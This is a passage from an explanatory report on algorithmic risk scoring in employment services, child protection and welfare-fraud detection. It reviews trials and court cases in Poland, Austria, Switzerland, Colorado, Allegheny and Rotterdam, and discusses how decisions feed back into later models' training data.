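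As in Allegheny, the advisers could go along with a result they did not trust. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch.

The figure may also understate the advisers' influence, because they entered the answers themselves. An adviser who wanted a client in profile II could pick a different "main obstacle" from the list, and the records would show no change to the profile. Caseworkers in Wisconsin did much the same with the CANS form. It is unclear how often this happened in Poland, but because advisers controlled the inputs, the low rate of changes is weaker evidence that they deferred to the system.

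Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The court ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government withdrew the system in 2019. The case did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether the advisers' power to change them had any practical effect.

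### Austria: can an adviser's final say make a score lawful?

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, started developing a model called AMAS in 2016, piloted it from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021. AMAS estimated the probability that a person would work a certain number of days within a set period. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the inputs as age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, work history, the regional labour market and the time already spent as a client. The court notes that the model left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

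The result put each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. The AMS wanted to spend most on the medium group because it expected support to make the most difference there, but a profiling model does not estimate who benefits from help. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group would still have had access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

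Advisers had the final say on the group. The data protection authority still banned the system in August 2020, partly because it doubted that their say would have much effect. It argued that interviews were getting shorter and that advisers might routinely adopt the computed value.

The legal question concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, the article forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, sided with the AMS in December 2020 because a human made the final decision.

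The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling three years later, relying on a new European Court of Justice judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Banks made the final decision on each loan but refused nearly everyone with a poor SCHUFA score. The European court held that calculating such a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An adviser's formal right to overrule AMAS therefore could not settle the matter, and the lower court had to find out how much the computed value would determine a person's group in practice.

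On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Its reasons, as PPC Land reports them, were mostly about procedure:

- Advisers always interviewed the person before they settled the assessment.
- They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check it.
- They had permission, and sometimes a duty, to correct the value, and the software could not overwrite a correction.
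- The AMS tracked corrections so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every result.

Allegheny's screeners worried about overriding the score too often, whereas an Austrian adviser would have attracted attention by never overriding it.

The court found no sign that, despite these rules, advisers would let AMAS decide for them. This finding concerns a well-designed procedure, and pilot figures on how often advisers corrected the value would make it more convincing. Polish advisers could also change a profile.

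The AMS won too late to save the algorithm. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted everything in autumn 2020 and lost about €2.5 million of work. He said that the AMS would not revive the system and that anyone starting today would probably use AI instead of the old regressions. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. An appeal could change the law for future tools but would not restore this one.

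### Why advisers reacted so differently

| | Switzerland, 2005 | Poland, 2014–2019 | Austria, planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did advisers have to use the result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did it affect? | Nothing, unless the adviser acted on it | The help a person could apply for | Access to the most expensive training |
| What if the adviser did nothing about it? | The adviser's own plan went ahead | The computed profile stood | The computed group stood |
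| How did advisers respond? | Their choices matched the top recommendation 12% of the time, with or without access | They reportedly changed under 1% of profiles | Compulsory use never began |

The Swiss and Polish percentages measure different things. The Swiss figure concerns the choice of programme, while a Polish adviser who left a profile unchanged still chose among the programmes it allowed. Neither figure shows whether the advisers were right, but the gap is large enough to need some explanation.

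The most likely explanation is that advisers in both countries did whatever took the least effort. The median Swiss adviser handled 163 clients during the trial, and opening the predictions was extra work that was neither rewarded nor required. In Poland, the easiest option was to leave the profile unchanged. Lack of time could therefore make advisers ignore a prediction in one system and accept it in the other. This is an inference from two countries that also differed in their software, laws and labour markets. No trial in employment services or child protection has compared a default with optional advice.

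The Swiss trial did test two other explanations. The hidden recommendations for the control group rule out the possibility that advisers didn't need the software because they already made the choices it recommended. For about 10% of clients in the Bern region, for instance, the software's top recommendation was to wait, while advisers assigned no programme to about 65%. The researchers also randomly varied how much statistical confidence the software required before it singled out the best options, and this did not change what advisers did.

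Behncke and colleagues could not tell from their data which of two explanations was right. Advisers may have trusted their own judgement more than the predictions, or they may have feared that a national version of the software would take away their freedom to decide. That fear had a precedent in Canada, where advisers saw a similar system as a threat to their jobs and helped to stop it before it came into use. Behncke and colleagues suggested paying advisers a bonus for following the predictions during a pilot. This would show whether the predictions worked, but it would also reward advisers for following bad ones.

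Some Swiss advisers may have ignored the predictions simply because they had other goals for their clients. In a separate survey about clients with few qualifications, only about 25% of advisers named a quick return to work as their main goal, although the law puts most weight on it. About 35% named lasting work, and 40% an improvement in the client's personal situation. A prediction of months worked in the next year is not much use to an adviser who is trying to help a client recover from a breakdown. The software also didn't account for the cost of programmes, which may partly explain why it recommended waiting so much less often than advisers did.

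Advisers also know things that no database holds, such as whether a client is motivated or about to lose a flat. This knowledge is the best argument for letting them depart from a prediction, but it does not explain well why Swiss and Polish advisers behaved differently. Polish advisers also met their clients in person, yet they hardly ever changed a profile. Swiss advisers who never opened a prediction could not have weighed it against what they knew about the client. Two earlier Swiss studies that Behncke and colleagues cite also found that advisers did no better than chance at picking the programmes most likely to lead to work.

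American unemployment offices avoid the problem of advisers ignoring predictions by not having them choose whom to refer to services. Since 1994, the offices have ranked new claimants by their estimated chance of using up their benefits and referred people from the top of the list until the places run out. A randomised evaluation in Kentucky found that the programme cut time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. That result supports referring people to services, but it does not show that those at the top of the list gained more than others would have.

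## What happens to families when workers have a score

A randomised trial in Colorado gives the best evidence on whether children are safer when caseworkers can see a risk score. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children reported to a large county's hotline between November 2020 and March 2022. Screening teams could see a score for just over half of them. Those children later had fewer hospital visits of the kind doctors associate with abuse and neglect, although teams investigated about 30% of referrals in both groups.

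### How the Colorado trial worked

When a household first came up, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. In the score group, the team could look up each child's score before discussing the referral. In the control group, the team saw no score and worked as usual. Because families split up and recombine, the assignment stayed with the mother. Children kept their assignment if they were reported again, which was important because 42% of them were during the trial.

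Teams did not have to look at the score, and their notes record one for 73% of the children in the score group. Grimon and Mills compared the whole score group with the whole control group, whether or not the team had looked. The results therefore estimate the effect of offering a score, which is what an agency controls.

The trial also needed a measure of harm that did not come from the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to count six kinds of visit and combined them into a harm index:

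harm = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆) / 6

Here each z is the child's number of visits of one kind, minus the control group's average, divided by the control group's standard deviation (a measure of how much children differ). This gives a rare kind of visit as much weight as a common one. The index was then rescaled so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The count began 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit for an older problem.

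| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, control group | Difference in the score group | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency visit that better care might have avoided | 13.7 | −1.6 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −16% | 0.59 |
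| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −34% | 0.14 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

On the combined index, the score group did better by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.10. Children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than the others, a gap about nine times the size of the improvement.

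The paper's abstract highlights a 21% fall in injury admissions, or 3.4 fewer per 100 children. The fall is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

Much of the benefit seems to come from a few children who suffered very high levels of harm. Grimon and Mills looked at the 1% of children with the highest index, who typically had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. About 1.5% of the control group and 0.6% of the score group were in this top 1%, a difference of about 20 children.

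### Reasons for caution about the trial

Grimon and Mills registered a plan before the analysis, which limits researchers' freedom to pick whichever results look best. The plan listed the six kinds of visit but did not say how to combine them, so the harm index was not pre-registered, and neither was the comparison of the top 1%. None of the six registered outcomes is statistically significant on its own at the 0.05 level, although all six effects are in the same direction. Most other ways of combining the outcomes give results similar to the index. The least favourable, which counts each visit once even if it fits several categories, shows a 13% fall (p = 0.10).

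The tool's developers were partners in the study and supplied the scores and group assignments. The randomisation went wrong twice. Early in the trial, their software overwrote some assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. The repair in March 2021 then moved 80 children from the control group to the score group. It also made the software randomise siblings separately when a referral listed no mother. If any sibling was assigned to the score group, the whole family was put in it, so a family with three siblings had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two.

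The analysis corrects for the number of siblings. As a severe test, Grimon and Mills assumed that the 80 children who switched groups had no relevant hospital visits. Under that assumption, the improvement shrank to 0.041 standard deviations and the p-value rose to 0.10.

The developers have an interest in a good result, but they did not control the evidence on harm, which came from the state's hospital association. Two checks also make the finding more believable. Teams tried and failed to open the score for 11% of the children in the score group, and these children did no better than the control group. Total hospital visits were also about the same in both groups, so families in the score group had not simply stopped going to hospital.

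Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool easily paid for itself. They multiply the 20 children by $62,500, a low estimate of what maltreatment costs the public per child, to get $1.25 million. Building and running the tool for two years cost about $280,000. The calculation depends on the unregistered top-1% result, and they acknowledge that many of the children may already have been maltreated before the trial.

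Another limitation is that the trial compared discussions with a score to discussions without one, which isn't the choice most agencies face. About two thirds of states use some version of a manual tool called Structured Decision Making, according to Allegheny County DHS. An automated score might add less where staff already use a manual tool.

### The same number of investigations, but different families

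Access to the score did not make teams more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, the investigation rate was almost the same at every score. This makes sense because the current allegation often decides whether the law requires or forbids an investigation, and 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the past year.

Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen different families from the control group, even among families with the same score. Grimon and Mills tested this by comparing the screened-out children in the two groups. Nobody investigated these children after that referral, so if those in the score group fared better, the likely reason is that they were in less danger to begin with. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the children whom teams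 did investigate, investigators who had not seen the scores found injuries on 11% in the score group and 6% in the control group.

The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with a score mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of discussions, compared with 59% without one (p = 0.059). They used words about timing, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", in 69%, compared with 65% (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some work piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed and what the caller was now alleging.

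In line with this explanation, the benefit came almost entirely from complicated referrals. Harm was lower with a score when the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. In other referrals, harm was about the same with or without a score.

Word counts are indirect evidence, however, and the differences are small. The score itself may not have mattered, because Grimon and Mills could not rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well. A trial could check this by giving some teams a summary of past referrals with no score.

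### Equity results and their uncertainty

In the control group, teams were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score. The gap was widest among children with below-median scores, at 43 points in the main regression. When the score was available to teams, the gap almost disappeared.

That result is encouraging, but it is based on very few children. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and one of the groups in this comparison has 23. Across all scores, the estimated reduction in the gap is 13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The pre-registered analysis, which used the full 1-to-20 scale instead of splitting children at the median, found no clear change either.

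In the control group, harm was also higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families than for other children. The estimates suggest that access to the score cut these four gaps by 55% to 82%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills added the comparison of girls and boys after registering their plan. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four gaps, but this was caused by a problem with a software command. The trial provides some evidence that the score did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but very little evidence about whether it widened or narrowed the gap between Black children and others.

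### Estimating what the score would have done alone

A county could not legally let the score alone decide which children to investigate, because the law requires investigations of some low-scoring children and forbids investigations of some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the county investigated the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. This divided the children into four groups.

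| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Use the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| **The team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit, R | Use the harm that occurred |

If y is the harm that occurred to a child in the bottom-left group, the estimate for that child is

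max(y − R, lowest possible harm)

Nobody knows how much an investigation reduces harm (R), so the researchers tried a wide range of values. They assumed R was the same for every child, although families that caseworkers have visited many times may gain less from another visit.

The assumption for the top-right group favours the rule, because under it the rule can drop families without any child coming to more harm. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule unless R was larger than one standard deviation, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The teams' advantage is within the margin of error, so the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong. But the estimate gives a county no reason to expect better results from automation.

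The paper also considers making investigation compulsory for the highest scores, a stricter version of Allegheny's default. In the control group, where teams saw no score, children with a score of 20 who were screened out had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. In the score group, it was 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). A compulsory threshold might therefore have helped teams without a score, but would have added little for teams that could see one.

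The fairness estimates need fewer assumptions because they concern only which children the rule would select. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without a score.

### The Douglas County trial and two other counties

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the other Colorado trial, in Douglas County, and published it as *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). The county randomly chose which teams could open the score, rather than assigning each family permanently to one group, so a family might come before a team without the score in March and a team with it in June. With even odds each time, only a quarter of families with two referrals, and an eighth of those with three, would never have come before a team with the score. The trial can still study the decision made on the day, but it is much worse at showing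 what happens to families afterwards, because most families that come back end up in both groups.

The effects on decisions were small. Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom ran the trial, report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and treated low-risk ones much as before. Grimon and Mills, citing an earlier version, add that discussions became a little shorter. They also note that the pandemic disrupted the trial and that it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The trial is therefore not evidence that the Douglas score failed to protect children.

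The Northampton County trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and tested what happened when supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Baron and colleagues found that foster placements and services increased for the children at highest risk, callers made fewer maltreatment referrals afterwards, and racial disparities did not visibly widen. In a separate trial, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in removals or later referrals, but the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

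A fall in later referrals is an improvement only if it reflects less maltreatment. Some of the fall may result directly from the extra placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might have reported. Hospital records would help to check whether maltreatment fell in Northampton.

Haim and Vaithianathan's study of a western county provides little evidence about outcomes because its results conflict. In one regression, children were about 3 percentage points less likely to be referred again within two years if the team had used the score. But in a simple comparison in the same paper, 56% of children were referred again when teams used the score and 51% when they did not. Teams chose when to use the score, so the two groups of children may have differed from the start.

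### Before and after in Allegheny

Allegheny County never randomised access to the AFST. Its first impact evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, used a before-and-after method called an interrupted time series. In its simplest form, the method fits

outcome = a + b × month + c × after launch + d × months since launch

where "after launch" is 0 before August 2016 and 1 from then on. The first two terms project the old trend forward. The estimate of c shows whether the outcome jumped at the launch, and d whether its trend changed.

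Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months. These definitions have the advantage of not depending on the score. But the agency itself chooses whether to take further action, and two months is a short time to learn that a child was in danger. Grimon and Mills read the evaluation as showing smaller racial disparities but less clear results for children's welfare.

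*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), a follow-up, examined the later lasso-based score and longer-term outcomes, including new referrals and removals. One of its measures of success was whether staff screened in more "higher risk" children. If the model defines who is higher risk, this measures only whether staff agree with the model, as did the figures in the county's original case for change.

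Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial. A before-and-after study cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. In Allegheny, the county introduced the high-risk default together with the score, and in late 2017 the hotline was short of staff while calls were rising. In Douglas County, screening teams investigated 8% to 10% less often in 2025 than in 2020 because the county was trying to correct the over-reporting of families of colour. Someone comparing the years before and after the tool's launch could easily have credited the tool with the drop.

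### Did the AFST narrow racial gaps?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used a stronger design to study race in Allegheny. A difference-in-differences estimate here is

(change for Black children) − (change for white children)

so anything that raised or lowered both groups' rates by the same amount cancels out. The estimate can still be wrong if something else affected the two groups differently, such as new training on racial bias or a change in who was calling the hotline. The researchers also used a triple difference, which subtracts the corresponding change in a further comparison group.

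Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening and removals. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among children whose referrals staff screened in, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. The size of the reductions and the precision of the estimates varied across scores. A replication by researchers who did not help build the AFST would be valuable.

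These results can be consistent with those of Fogliato and colleagues, who found the same 9-point gap in screening before and after the launch. Their gap covers all referrals, while the county's figure compares families with similar scores. Staff followed the score more closely after the launch, which alone would have widened the overall gap because Black families tend to score higher. Fairer treatment of families with the same score could have offset this effect.

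Which of the two gaps matters more depends on whether Black and white children with the same score face the same danger. The hospital data on abusive injuries suggest that they may not, since high scores in Allegheny predicted those injuries less well for Black children.

### National comparisons

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examines the effects of risk scoring tools across 121 US counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, adopting a tool had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments and narrowed racial gaps, but it may have led to more interventions for poor children. They note that the study concerns tools that agencies use after deciding to investigate. It is therefore better evidence about uses like Los Angeles's supervision of open investigations than about hotline scores.

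Wu's working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares counties before and after they adopted screening algorithms, using national records from 2010 to 2023. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. Wu argues that caseworkers under time pressure default to the algorithm and analyse cases less carefully.

That is a serious worry, but the fall in confirmations could have a less worrying explanation. Some states have a less intrusive assessment that never ends in a formal finding. If a score leads teams to send more low-risk families to that assessment, confirmations will fall even if caseworkers analyse cases as carefully as ever. Wu's explanation also fits poorly with both Colorado counties, where researchers saw little sign of deference to the score.

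### How a score can help without changing many minds

Teams in Douglas County almost never changed a decision after they saw a score, while teams in the other Colorado county apparently made better decisions with one. This may be because Douglas teams saw the score after reaching a preliminary decision, so it could only confirm or reverse that decision. Teams in the other county heard the score before their discussion. A high score might have prompted someone to ask who had custody, and the team might have based its decision on the answer. In that case, no one would have reported changing their mind, and a researcher looking for reversals would have missed the score's influence.

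A few changed decisions may also be enough to produce a measurable benefit. The 20 or so children who avoided the most extreme harm were less than 1% of the score group. In Douglas County, the score changed two decisions among 207 referrals, also about 1%. These percentages measure different things, but both are small enough that a tool could matter a great deal to a few children while most caseworkers correctly report that it rarely affects their decisions.

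The 21% fall in injuries is harder to explain in this way. Suppose access to the score led teams to investigate 10 different children in every 100. To prevent 3.4 injury admissions, each swap would have to prevent about a third of an admission, roughly twice the control-group average per child. That is possible if the children swapped in were in unusual danger, but the true effect may well be smaller than 21%.

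Both Colorado trials found small effects or none on decisions to investigate. Their hospital results differed, but the Douglas trial could not detect an effect of that kind. Differences in procedure could explain the different results, but the counties also differed in wealth, in how they randomised and in how far the pandemic disrupted their work. Comparing showing the score early with showing it late would take a much larger trial. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations was barely detectable among 4,681 children, and the difference between early and late is presumably smaller than that.

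## How decisions become the next model's data

An agency records its response to each referral in a database. Its software uses the same database to score the family next time, and modellers use it to fit the next version of the model. If a score influenced the decision, the new data partly reflect the old model, which creates a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses the broader term "performative prediction" for predictions that change what they predict because people act on them.

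### Following one referral into the database

In the Allegheny example, a teacher reports that a pupil is hungry and that the parents seem to be using drugs. If staff close the referral after seeing the score, the record ends there unless somebody calls again. If they send an investigator, the database may gain a finding, a services case or a foster care placement. A few years later, a modeller looks up whether the child entered foster care and uses the answer to train a new model.

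Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of this process that the decision alters. Their five types would look like this after the teacher's call:

| What the decision alters | Example | Type of loop |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes the agency can learn from | An investigation produces a finding, while a closed referral produces none | Machine-learning model loop |
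| The outcome | Drug treatment prevents a removal, or a home visit leads to one | Outcome loop |
| The recorded facts that go into a score | The investigation counts as past involvement at the next call | Feature loop |
| The family | A parent stops using drugs for good, or loses a job because of the investigation | Individual loop |
| Who comes to the agency's attention | The teacher stops calling because nothing happened last time | Sampling loop |

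Several of these loops can run at once, and they can reduce errors as well as increase them. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a website initially underestimated how much one group of users liked a video. Each recommendation produced accurate new data on what those users clicked, and the error disappeared. Whether a loop helps therefore depends largely on how informative the new records are.

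### Families nobody investigated

A child protection agency learns most about the families it investigates, much as a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This problem, called selective labels, can mislead a model in two opposite ways.

Suppose an agency receives referrals about 100 families of type A and 100 of type B. In each type, 10 families have a child in danger. The agency investigates 60 type A families and 30 type B families, chosen at random within each type, and it always recognises danger when a child in an investigated family is in danger.

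| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 10 | 10 |
| Families investigated | 60 | 30 |
| Children in danger found | 6 | 3 |
| Apparent risk if uninvestigated families count as safe | 6% | 3% |
| Apparent risk if the modellers leave them out | 10% | 10% |

If the modellers count uninvestigated families as safe, type A looks twice as dangerous as type B, only because the agency investigated it twice as often. Leaving out the uninvestigated families solves the problem here, but only because the agency chose which families to investigate at random. In practice, screeners hear the caller's account, which the model may not use, and try to pick the worst cases. If their 30 investigations of type B families included 6 of the 10 children in danger, the apparent risk would be 20%, twice the true figure.

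The developers of version 2 of the AFST excluded children whom staff had screened out from the training data, so they avoided the first error but not necessarily the second. Ordinary testing may not reveal either error, because the test data usually have the same gaps as the training data.

Los Angeles may be creating a new gap of this kind by closing some low-scoring referrals before anyone visits the family. These referrals will have no investigation findings, so a future model will have less evidence about families with low scores.

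A change in where an agency looks can also distort a model. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public agencies in five countries other than the United States. One interviewee built models for a regional police department that had very few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, the department's intelligence staff looked into car washes, which police had hardly investigated before. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

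Forced labour is a known problem in that industry, so the predictions about car washes may have been right. But the model wrongly treated unchecked places as safe. The tip-off started this shift rather than the model, but a loop would form if the police then used the model to decide where to look next.

### When the agency changes the outcome

Fybish and Susnjak use two medical examples to show that acting on a prediction can make it look wrong or make it come true. In the first, a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges extra care, which prevents the readmission. In the second, doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies. A model retrained on such records would underestimate the risk of readmission and overestimate the risk of death.

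Suppose that 20 out of every 100 families with a certain history would lose a child to foster care without help, and that services reduce this to 12. A model fitted to families who received these services would estimate their risk at 12%, which is correct as long as they keep getting them. If staff stop offering help because of the lower estimate, the risk returns to 20%.

An agency's decisions can also make a model look more accurate. This is a particular concern when the model predicts removal, because only the agency can start one. If modellers tested such a model on the extra foster placements from the Northampton County trial, its high scores would look more accurate than before, even if the children had been in no more danger. The extra placements may have been justified, but the removal records alone could not show that.

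Acting on a model's predictions can quickly make the model less accurate. The head of a predictive policing project told Veale and colleagues that the model's accuracy "just tanked" in the first four weeks of a trial, when officers started patrolling the places it flagged. The team could not tell whether criminals had moved elsewhere or the police had dealt with the easiest cases first.

### One family, two referrals

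In the feature loop, a decision can raise a family's next score as soon as it enters the records, even if no one retrains the model. Suppose the teacher's referral is borderline and the county decides to investigate. The investigator finds no immediate danger, but opens a case for services and persuades the mother to enter a publicly funded drug treatment programme. She recovers, and the county closes the case. Ten months after the teacher's call, a neighbour reports a loud argument.

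The table compares this family with an identical one whose first referral the county screened out. The weights are invented, but the calculation is the same as in the AFST's logistic regression. A family with no record starts at −3.0, which corresponds to a 5% chance of removal.

| Record at the second call | Weight | First referral screened out | First referral investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral in the past year | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
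| Past case for services | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Drug treatment | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Total, starting from −3.0 | | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Estimated chance of removal | | 8% | 14% |

The teacher's call raises both estimates however the county responds, and the county's response accounts for the rest of the difference. On the scale Grimon and Mills report for their Colorado county, the investigated family would score 15 and the other family lower. The investigated family is now more likely to be investigated again, even though the mother is doing better than before.

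The higher estimate is misleading in this comparison because the families were identical until a screener made a borderline decision. It may still be right on average, since families who need drug treatment may well lose children to foster care more often than others. A model could correct some of the error if its predictors distinguished an investigation that found nothing, or a treatment that worked, from one that ended badly.

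Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, gives a general form of this process, using the example of a parole officer who assesses the same person again and again. Let pᵢ be the chance that assessment i classifies the person as high-risk, and let Xᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Everyone starts with p₁ = ½, and after that

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

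A person classified as high-risk the first time has a two-thirds chance of a high-risk result the second time, compared with one-third for a person first classified as low-risk. Early results matter most because the weight on the latest result, which is 1/(i + 1) at the i-th classification, shrinks as the history grows.

Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of blue balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In Laufer's model, identical people can therefore end up with very different risk levels by chance alone.

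The result depends on how much each decision counts. If each draw adds a tenth of a ball, a first blue draw raises the chance of blue from 50% to 52%, and nearly everyone stays fairly close to 50%. If each draw adds ten balls, the chance rises to 92%, and most people end up near 0% or 100%. A standard validation study would probably miss this effect because it usually scores people once and checks what happens to them over the next year or two.

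Laufer calls these results purely theoretical. They also combine two loops, because p stands both for the chance of a high-risk label and for the person's real tendency to break the rules. The model therefore can't distinguish whether p rises because the person's record has grown or because their life has got worse. Child protection also differs from the model in that families rarely go through dozens of assessments, and many of the AFST's predictors count only recent events, so part of any increase in the score wears off. However, repeat referrals were common in the Colorado trial, so the loop could still matter.

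### What staff write down

Staff also influence the data through what they choose to record. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared risk forms and case notes completed by the same caseworkers for 2,000 cases in Washington State. The form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), rates each risk factor from 0 to 5, and more than 30 states have adopted it. The cases are old, since the team that first coded the notes published its report in 2002.

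The notes and the forms often differed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed "no risk" on that point in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse. Forms also showed risk where the notes did not. When the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves, 45% of the forms still rated the risk as moderate or higher.

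These figures do not show whether the form or the notes were right. Saxena and colleagues point out that a caseworker might report past sexual abuse on the form but write in the notes that the child is now safe because a parent has stepped in. The caseworker may also have completed the form and the notes at different times. But a model that uses only the form gets the rating without the explanation in the notes.

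Saxena and colleagues also used the form's items to predict its overall risk rating. Of the items that raised the rating, "cooperation with agency" had the strongest effect, with each extra point of risk raising the odds of a higher rating by about 52%. Caseworkers supplied both the item scores and the overall rating, so the result may show only that caseworkers who find a parent difficult also judge the child to be at greater risk, not that uncooperative parents are more dangerous. A model that uses this item could still give a family a higher risk score at the next referral because a parent was angry at the last investigator.

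A full loop forms when people change their entries because of the tool. Wisconsin caseworkers did this with the CANS form, and an Allegheny worker did it with allegation types. Tax auditors have a similar opportunity because they investigate fraud and also supply the cases that train the next model. One tax official told Veale and colleagues that an auditor who found a first case of fraud might be tempted to wait and let more accumulate. The official also kept the model's risk indicators from auditors, in case they limited their investigations to those indicators.

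Callers also affect the data. One police modeller described a woman who called the police whenever her child was out after 10 pm and usually reported half an hour later that everything was fine. The model began to predict that children go missing at 10 pm, so the modeller removed her calls by hand. Repeated calls in a custody dispute could distort a child protection model in the same way.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

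The city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and selects some of them for re-examination every year. Until 2021, it used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of those it re-examined. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the story with the magazine *WIRED*, obtained the model, its code and much of its training data, which the city disclosed by accident. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe their findings in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, which dates the model's first use to 2017, while the city dates it to 2018.

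The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments. It scored each person from 0 to 1, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring people each year. The modellers had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a story from the series republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Each investigation supplied a yes-or-no label for "illegality", a broad term that could include failing to report a change in income or living arrangements.

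The city retrained the model every year, adding results from random checks, "theme" investigations of particular groups, and investigations of people the model had selected. Each year's model therefore helped determine whose results would train the next one.

| | Training data | Welfare recipients in general |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of "illegality" | About 50% | About 21%, according to random checks |
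| Aged under 27 | 52 people (0.4%) | 6.9%, or about 880 people in a sample of the same size |

One would expect the difference in the first row if investigators had mostly looked where they already suspected a problem. The second row is more worrying, because age affected the score more than any other fact, and younger people scored higher. The model had only 52 examples for estimating the risk of people under 27. If many of these had come from tip-offs or an investigation of young men in one neighbourhood, they would be weak evidence about other young people.

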